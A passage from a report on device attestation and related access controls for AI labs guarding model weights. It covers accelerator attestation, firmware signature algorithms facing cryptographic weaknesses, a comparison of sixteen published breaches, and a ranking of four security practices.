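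The framework is a design for others to build, so it is not yet evidence that such checks catch intruders. Fr0ntierX and Invary work in this field and stand to benefit if companies adopt it. The framework covers programs running in TEEs, mostly on servers, but researchers do most of their daily work outside TEEs. A lab could therefore follow the whole framework on its servers and still have no continuous attestation on its laptops.

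### Attestation for AI accelerators

An AI accelerator normally takes instructions from the server it sits in, called the host. An intruder who controls the host may be able to read the accelerator's memory or load his own code onto it. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues would make the accelerator secure even when the host is not.

Each accelerator would have an identity key from the factory, stored where the host can't reach it. The accelerator would measure its firmware at start-up and sign the measurements. A lab's systems would check that the accelerator was genuine and had approved firmware before sending it any weights. Accelerators that train a model together would also check each other before exchanging data, without relying on their hosts.

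A service that holds the keys to encrypted weights can act as the relying party, releasing a key only to an accelerator that has passed attestation. A thief who copied the encrypted files would then still need a genuine, approved machine to read them. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for protecting machine-learning models on devices that customers own.

The accelerator would also accept only firmware with the manufacturer's signature, even if someone with full control of the host tried to install other firmware. Thiergart and colleagues consider this essential because the firmware carries out all the other protections, including attestation.

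A compromised host might run approved operations in an order that leaks data, even if each operation is harmless on its own. To guard against this, the firmware could check the sequence of operations as well as each one. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, took this approach. Alternatively, the lab could combine operations into larger blocks and test each block as a whole. This doesn't require the chip maker's help, but it makes the lab's software harder to write.

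No accelerator on the market met all these requirements when the draft came out in March 2026. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation and code checks depended on a TEE in the server's main processor. Commercial products were also not meant to stop physical attacks, which is a serious gap for a standard meant to defend against the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues list the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question. The missing features take years to develop, so a lab that wants them by 2028 or 2029 has to negotiate with chip makers well before it places an order.

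### Signature algorithms fixed in hardware

All these forms of attestation assume that nobody can forge a signature without the private key. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms meant to resist both conventional and quantum computers.

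The two companies recommended a faster move to the post-quantum standards, which replace public-key methods for exchanging keys and signing data. The weaknesses are therefore probably in older public-key algorithms, not in the hash functions that chips use for measurements. *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier thinks the problem concerns elliptic-curve systems. Schneier later said a source had told him that P-256 was broken. Many TPMs, security keys and phones use this elliptic curve, but neither company has confirmed that it is affected.

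If someone could forge signatures, the damage would depend on whose key was involved.

| Key | What a forger could do | Difficulty of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| One device's attestation key | Send false reports in that device's name | Moderate if the chip supports a newer algorithm; otherwise the lab needs a new chip |
| The key a manufacturer uses to vouch for its chips | Make imaginary chips look genuine | High, because every chip needs a new certificate |
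| The key a manufacturer uses to sign firmware | Make devices accept malicious firmware as an official update | Sometimes impossible, if the hardware can check only one kind of signature |

Firmware signing is the hardest to repair. A web browser can get a new algorithm in an ordinary update, but the code that checks a computer's first firmware is often built into the chip. Manufacturers make this code unchangeable so that intruders can't tamper with it, which means the manufacturers can't update it either.

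On 2 December, the NSA (2026) warned operators of national security systems that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and that some equipment may need replacing. Stevens (2026), in *Post-quantum cryptography*, reports a similar warning from Dell executives, whose company has a commercial interest in selling newer servers.

Because hardware stays in use for years, the decision is urgent even if no attack is practical yet. A server bought in January 2027 and kept for six years will still be running in 2033. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the US government has brought forward its own deadline for completing the switch, from 2035 to 2030. New equipment for national security systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Most AI labs' purchases don't fall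 under that rule, but it gives suppliers a reason to offer suitable products.

A spy can record encrypted messages today and read them years later, once he can break the encryption, but he can't use a signature-forging method from 2030 to get past an attestation check in 2026. A lab therefore has time to replace equipment in order of importance, provided it finishes before forgery becomes practical.

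Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, and to finish critical systems earlier. They did not say whether this includes hardware with fixed algorithms. Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle also support a faster switch, according to Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Their support matters for attestation because several of them design the chips or run the services it depends on.

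Building a post-quantum algorithm permanently into hardware could repeat the mistake. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an AI-found attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. The attack affected no production systems. Otto quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the long-term mathematics behind two of the US standards, including the signature standard ML-DSA, although its attack does not break them in practice.

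A root of trust that nobody can update may fail if its signature algorithm is broken, but letting anyone update it would make it worthless. Chip makers can reduce the problem by including two algorithms based on different mathematics and requiring valid signatures from both, so that a forger would have to break both. For the first firmware a device runs, they can also use signatures that rely only on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for decades. These signatures are larger and need careful management, but manufacturers sign firmware rarely enough for that to be practical.

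Before buying a laptop, server or accelerator, a lab can ask the supplier which algorithm checks the first firmware, which one signs attestation reports, and whether either can be changed after delivery. The supplier should be able to answer all three questions for each device. An old algorithm may be acceptable in a laptop with a three-year life. An accelerator that will hold model weights into the 2030s is a much riskier purchase if neither algorithm can be changed.

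## What attestation would have changed in the known breaches

Boot attestation would probably have made no difference to most well-documented breaches. The intruders usually stole a password or a login session, or ran a program on a laptop whose firmware had not been tampered with. Accepting logins only from company devices, identified by keys that can't leave those devices, would have stopped or hindered more of these breaches.

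Four practices are worth comparing:

- Attested start-up gives a device access only if its signed start-up measurements match approved ones.
- A company-device rule lets staff log in only from computers the organisation manages, and ties their logins and sessions to keys in those computers' security chips.
- Posture checks test a device's current settings whenever it requests access.
- Peripheral identity checks make a printer, camera or screen prove which device it is before it joins the network.

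### Sixteen cases compared

Every verdict in the table is an inference from published accounts. "Blocks" means the practice would probably have stopped the intrusion in the form it took. "Limits" means the intruders would probably have got less or lost their access sooner. "Misses" means the practice would have changed little. "May" marks a verdict that depends on unpublished details or on how strictly the organisation applied the practice.

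The table takes each practice by itself. Attested start-up, for example, asks only whether a computer's firmware is approved, not who owns the computer.

| Case | Attested start-up | Company devices, bound keys | Posture checks | Peripheral identity | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's phone, printer and decoder | Misses | May limit | Blocks | Misses | Genuine devices with default passwords or a missing update |
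| Akira webcam | Misses | May block | Misses | Misses | Entry through remote desktop; the camera was genuine |
| Verkada's customers | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | The intruder used the vendor's account |
| Neighbour's Wi-Fi | Misses | Blocks | Misses | Misses | A password alone was enough to join |
| Target | Misses | May block | Misses | Misses | Credentials stolen from a contractor |
| LastPass developer's laptop | Misses | Misses | May limit | Misses | Company laptop; someone had tampered with its security software |
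| LastPass engineer's desktop | Misses | Blocks | Misses | Misses | The work vault opened on any computer |
| CircleCI | Misses | Blocks | Misses | Misses | The thief used the session elsewhere |
| 3CX | Misses | Blocks | Misses | Misses | A stolen password worked on the VPN |
| Safe | Misses | Limits | Misses | Misses | Stolen sessions, but the malware stayed on the laptop |
| OpenAI, TanStack | Misses | Misses | May block | Misses | Two devices lacked new package settings |
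| OpenAI, Hacktron's test | Misses | Unclear | Misses | Misses | The route ran through online accounts |
| OpenAI, hidden recorder | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | The recorder never joined the network |
| LoJax | Limits | Misses | May block | Misses | Altered firmware on older or badly configured computers |
| MoonBounce | Limits | Misses | Misses | Misses | Altered firmware |
| BlackX | Limits | Misses | May block | Misses | An old boot loader that computers still trusted |

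This section leaves out the casino fish tank breach and the 2023 theft from OpenAI's staff forum because too little is known about how the intruders got in.

The company-device rule might have changed eight of the 16 cases, posture checks five, attested start-up three and peripheral identity checks none. The cases are a small and uneven sample, so these counts are not rates. They also don't measure harm, and one firmware implant that lets a spy read a lab's research for five years could harm the lab more than several stolen passwords.

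### Attested start-up and firmware recovery

LoJax and MoonBounce changed code on the firmware chip, so an affected laptop's measurements should have stopped matching the approved ones. Because the hackers were already inside the network by then, attestation could have limited the breaches but not prevented them. A check at every start-up might have exposed an implant within days instead of years.

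The conclusion about LoJax is the weaker of the two. LoJax worked only on computers whose chip protections were flawed or misconfigured. These computers were among the least suited to attestation, because on many of them an intruder might also have been able to alter the code that takes the first measurement.

In the BlackX case, the hackers installed an old but genuine Microsoft boot loader. A verifier would have rejected it only if someone had removed that version from the list of approved software.

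In the other 13 cases, there is no public evidence that the intruders altered anything a start-up measurement covers. The two OpenAI devices in the TanStack attack would probably have passed attestation, because the malware arrived in a software package that ran after start-up. It is less certain that the LastPass developer's laptop would have passed, because the company never found out how the intruder got onto it.

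A lab that finds altered firmware has to remove it. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018; NIST SP 800-193) covers protecting firmware against unauthorised changes, detecting any that occur, and recovering from them quickly and securely. It is written for manufacturers, but buyers can also use it to choose equipment.

The firmware supplier AMI explains the three grades in the guidelines. A "protected" computer protects its firmware but may be unable to restore it. A "recoverable" computer can detect corrupted firmware and replace it. A "resilient" computer meets all the guidelines. Every critical component must comply, so a server with well-protected main firmware but an unprotected network card might not qualify for any grade.

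LoJax's victims would have been spared a manual repair if their computers could restore their own firmware. But recovery restores the approved firmware, including any flaws in it. The lab may also not know about the repair unless the computer reports it. It needs to know, because an intruder who altered the firmware probably has access to other machines.

### Company devices and bound keys

The company-device rule would have made the clearest difference in the attack through the LastPass engineer's home computer. If LastPass had accepted only company computers, the stolen master password and cookie would not have opened the work vault. That could have protected the customer backups, though the rule would not have stopped the earlier intrusion, which was on a company laptop.

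At 3CX, the hackers entered the VPN with an employee's stolen credentials. Requiring a company device to connect would have stopped them there. They could still have tried to infect his work computer, but they had relied on a trading program that was on his personal one.

The neighbouring Wi-Fi case is similar, since the hackers had a password but no key from one of the organisation's own laptops.

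Whether attestation would have helped in the Akira and Target breaches depends on which systems and people the rule covered. It would have helped against Akira if the remote desktop service had required a company device and the intruders had logged in with stolen credentials instead of exploiting a flaw. Target would have had to apply the rule to its contractors, and many companies hesitate to issue laptops to contractors such as a heating firm.

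#### Sessions used elsewhere

CircleCI wrote that the stolen session let the intruder impersonate the engineer "in a remote location". A session bound to the engineer's laptop would have stopped working elsewhere within minutes. The intruder could have tried to work through the laptop instead, but only while it was switched on and connected, and with a greater chance of being noticed.

That protection was not publicly available in 2022, and it may still not fit CircleCI's case exactly. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) announced in April, in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, that Google's version was publicly available in Chrome on Windows, with macOS to follow, but the malicious files CircleCI listed were for a Mac. The thief had also stolen a single sign-on session, which opens many services after one login, and Google was still working on extending the device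 binding from the sign-on service to the others.

At Safe, bound sessions would have hindered the hackers but might not have stopped them. They were probably using the developer's sessions on their own machines, but their malware gave them time to switch to working through his laptop. Safe would also have had to bind both browser cookies and the sessions that programs use to control its cloud systems.

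### Posture checks on current settings

All three devices in Microsoft's 2019 case had a fault that a simple check could have found. Printers usually can't run posture-check software, so a lab would need to test them from outside, for instance with a scanner that tries the manufacturer's password. Microsoft recommended routine audits of settings and updates for this reason.

The TanStack case is harder to judge. A posture check that refused access to any device without the new package settings might have kept the malware away from the code repositories. But OpenAI was installing those settings in stages, so a strict check would have locked out everyone still waiting for them. A lab in that position could enforce the check first on its most sensitive repositories, such as those that hold signing certificates, and give their users the new settings before anyone else.

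Posture checks would probably have missed CircleCI's malware, because the laptop had antivirus software that detected nothing. They are more likely to have helped at LastPass, where someone had tampered with the security software on a developer's laptop. If a check had detected that the software was no longer reporting properly, it might have cut the laptop off, unless the intruder could also fake a healthy report.

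For BlackX, attestation would have had to check whether the computer still trusted the old boot loader, not only whether Secure Boot was on.

### Identity checks on peripherals

The printer, phone and decoder in Microsoft's case belonged to the victims, as did the webcam in the Akira attack, so all four would have passed an identity check. The recorder in OpenAI's conference room would never have undergone one.

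An identity check stops equipment that an outsider brings in and plugs into a network socket. Mandiant's figures suggest that attackers do use this method, but not often.

More usefully, the network can treat each kind of device differently once it has identified the device. Even without certificates, a lab can start separating devices by reserving certain sockets and a Wi-Fi network for office equipment. Microsoft advises companies to watch for odd behaviour, such as a printer browsing internal documents on SharePoint.

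### What deployments have achieved

#### Google

Google's *BeyondCorp Building a Healthy Fleet* (King, Janosko and colleagues, 2018) is the fullest published account of running such checks on a large scale. It lists ten kinds of threat and matches each to a control. Unknown devices are matched to an inventory, stolen logins to strong authentication of both user and device, and intruders who stay hidden for a long time to a "remotely verifiable platform state", which includes attestation. The breach cases support these matches, since attestation did best against implants built to last and device identity did best against stolen logins.

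Coverage was never complete. King and colleagues call uniform deployment across every device "a mythical state", partly because different operating systems support different controls. They recommend a time limit on every exception, and argue that if people keep renewing an exception, the control isn't working and needs a new design.

Google found this hard to put into practice. *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened after most staff had moved off the old privileged network. Employees whose software didn't work with the new system could grant themselves an exception by selecting from a list of known problems. Management's interest then waned, the remaining work was underfunded, and the team switched off the data analysis it had used to find such problems. More people gained exceptions, in groups of dozens to thousands.

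Any company computer could connect directly to printers, even on the network that otherwise gave no special access. Google eventually closed this gap by moving printing to another company's cloud service. That removed the local connection but made Google depend on another supplier, and the same kind of dependence exposed Verkada's customers.

In 2023, about 14 years after the project began, Google was still moving some uses off its VPN. A lab has fewer old systems to convert, but it shouldn't expect the last few percent to be quick.

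#### Microsoft and LastPass

Microsoft runs a company-wide security programme called the Secure Future Initiative (SFI). By April 2025 it had deployed 98,000 hardened devices for access to sensitive production systems, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025). That November, Microsoft reported that all access to production required a locked-down device, and that 99.6 percent of users and devices had multifactor authentication. Progress across the whole programme is slower, with three objectives at their target, three nearly there and twelve with significant progress, according to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026).

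These figures are better evidence for the company-device rule than for attested start-up, because a locked-down device is not necessarily attested. They do show that a very large company can require special computers for its most sensitive work.

LastPass's policy still allows staff to work on personal devices with explicit approval, according to the ICO's *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025). The number of approvals matters because even one, for a senior engineer, could reopen the route the thief used.

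#### Effects on incidents

Ackerman and colleagues come closest to reporting a measured effect. They observed "a significant reduction in session theft" for sessions that Google had bound to devices, but they gave no figure and did not explain how they measured it. Google also has an interest in the result, since it built the feature and wants websites to adopt it. The claim is still believable because binding a session to a device directly limits a thief's ability to use it elsewhere. In May 2026 Google turned the feature on by default for Workspace, its office software, in Chrome on Windows, according to its *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026), and this wider use could produce better data.

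Neither of Google's accounts of BeyondCorp compares the number of intrusions before and after Google introduced a control, and Microsoft's progress figures measure coverage rather than intrusions. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because companies usually change several defences at once and attackers change their methods too.

#### Costs

Attestation adds little technical delay. *TPM-Attest* (2026), which describes a system for catching cheats in computer games on Linux, reports that a computer's first attestation takes about 15 seconds and each later one takes under three. For Keylime, an open-source attestation tool used on servers, it reports about 12 seconds for the first and under three for each later one.

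Hardware costs more but is affordable for a large lab. Buying a second, hardened laptop for each of 300 engineers with access to production, at $2,000 each, would cost $600,000, less than 1 percent of the training cost that RAND cites for GPT-4. Most of the expense is for staff to maintain the reference values, convert old applications and help people who are locked out.

### Objections and replies

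#### Research machines change constantly

A system that had to recognise every program on a researcher's laptop would fail constantly. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites experiments by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected operating system updates made healthy machines fail continuous attestation. The researchers also found five weaknesses that let attackers avoid detection. Automatically generating the list of approved software reduces these problems, but the machines still need constant monitoring.

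This objection applies strongly to measuring every program on a laptop but only weakly to measuring start-up, because firmware, boot loaders and the core of the operating system change far less often than a researcher's packages. The IT team also usually controls those changes.

Continuous checks make more sense on servers with a fixed job. If a server only stores weights, for example, a new script is a good reason for alarm. In an experiment in *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), researchers ran an unapproved script on a server that Keylime was monitoring. Keylime could detect this kind of violation in under a second, and cutting the server off from the others took about three seconds.

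#### Old devices lack a root of trust

A lab can't attest a printer that has no suitable chip. It can limit the attestation requirement to servers that hold model weights and laptops of people who can access them, where a breach would do the most harm, and keep old peripherals on a separate network.

This reply fails for old equipment that needs broad access, such as a server that manages other servers. The lab should replace that equipment even if it still works.

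#### Repairs lock people out

*Peacock* (2026), a paper on monitoring firmware, explains that each TPM has its own permanent key. If a repair replaces the motherboard and the TPM with it, the lab's system can no longer recognize the laptop, and the lab has to register it again. A firmware update can also cause failures on many machines at once. If 2 percent of a lab's 2,000 laptops failed after an update and each owner lost half a day, the lab would lose 20 working days.

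Google created an intermediate level of trust for known devices that fail a check. These devices can still reach the software needed to repair them, but not sensitive systems. Staff also get a grace period for less urgent updates. A lab can keep registered spare laptops so that a researcher whose laptop is broken can keep working.

An intruder could also exploit any process for restoring access, for example by phoning the help desk and posing as a researcher with a failed laptop. Staff should therefore confirm the person's identity through a separate channel before registering a device or granting an exception, and exceptions should expire automatically.

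#### Staff privacy

Start-up measurements identify firmware and operating system versions, not documents or messages. This may reassure employees who worry that attestation lets their employer watch what they do. Bound sessions can reveal even less. Ackerman and colleagues say that Chrome uses a different key for each session and sends the website no device identifier or attestation data, so websites can't use the keys to track people.

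Because of that privacy, a lab needs a separate check of who owns the device and whether its firmware is sound. The lab should tell staff what the check collects.

Posture checks can be more intrusive, because a list of installed programs may reveal private interests. Requiring staff to work on company devices reduces this problem. If LastPass had instead tried to make home computers safe for work, it would have had to inspect the program its engineer used to watch films.

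### A ranking for an AI lab

| Rank | Practice | Cases it might have changed | Feasibility | Other controls it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company devices with bound keys | 8 of 16 | Good for company-only logins; binding depends on each service | Limits on what one person can do; checks on packages |
| 2 | Posture checks on current settings | 5 of 16 | Good on managed laptops; printers need outside scans | Malware detection; exceptions that expire |
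| 3 | Attested start-up | 3 of 16 | Moderate; easiest on identical servers | Firmware recovery; monitoring after start-up |
| 4 | Peripheral identity checks | 0 of 16 | Mixed; many old devices can't hold a secure key | A separate network; audits of settings |

A lab can start by linking its device inventory to its access decisions, which King and colleagues recommend as a first milestone. This blocks unknown computers from internal services and gives the lab the list of its own devices that all four practices need. The lab can then introduce bound keys, starting with the engineers who can change production systems or access the weights.

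Posture checks come second mainly because they take little extra work on laptops that a lab already manages. They need frequent revision. A check written before the TanStack attack would probably not have covered the minimum age of a software package.

A lab that expects to be targeted by a foreign intelligence service should give attested start-up higher priority. The three cases it would have limited all involved espionage groups, and two of the other practices do little once such a group has altered a computer's firmware. Partial coverage would still help, and the lab could start with the servers that hold weights, where the software is uniform and a replacement for a failed machine may be available. When it buys new equipment, it can ask for recovery features that meet SP 800-193.

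Labs should add peripheral identity checks last, but they should not wait until then to separate peripherals from the rest of the network. Separation is cheaper and would have helped in the Microsoft and Akira cases, where identity checks alone would not have.

Competition may affect which security controls are feasible as much as technology does. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by AsiaOne, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, controls that staff barely notice are the most likely to last. Bound sessions renew in the background, whereas a strict list of approved programs interrupts people every day.

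None of the four practices limits what an authorised person can do on an approved computer, so a lab also needs narrower access to code, a second person's approval for sensitive actions, and limits on how much data can leave. Controlling where software comes from is a more direct defence against the TanStack attack. Microsoft says it has completed about 89 percent of the network isolation that keeps its development systems from downloading directly from public package stores.

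None of the four practices would have protected Verkada's customers or OpenAI's conference room. A lab can ask a camera supplier which of the supplier's employees can view recordings, but someone has to search the room to find a hidden recorder.
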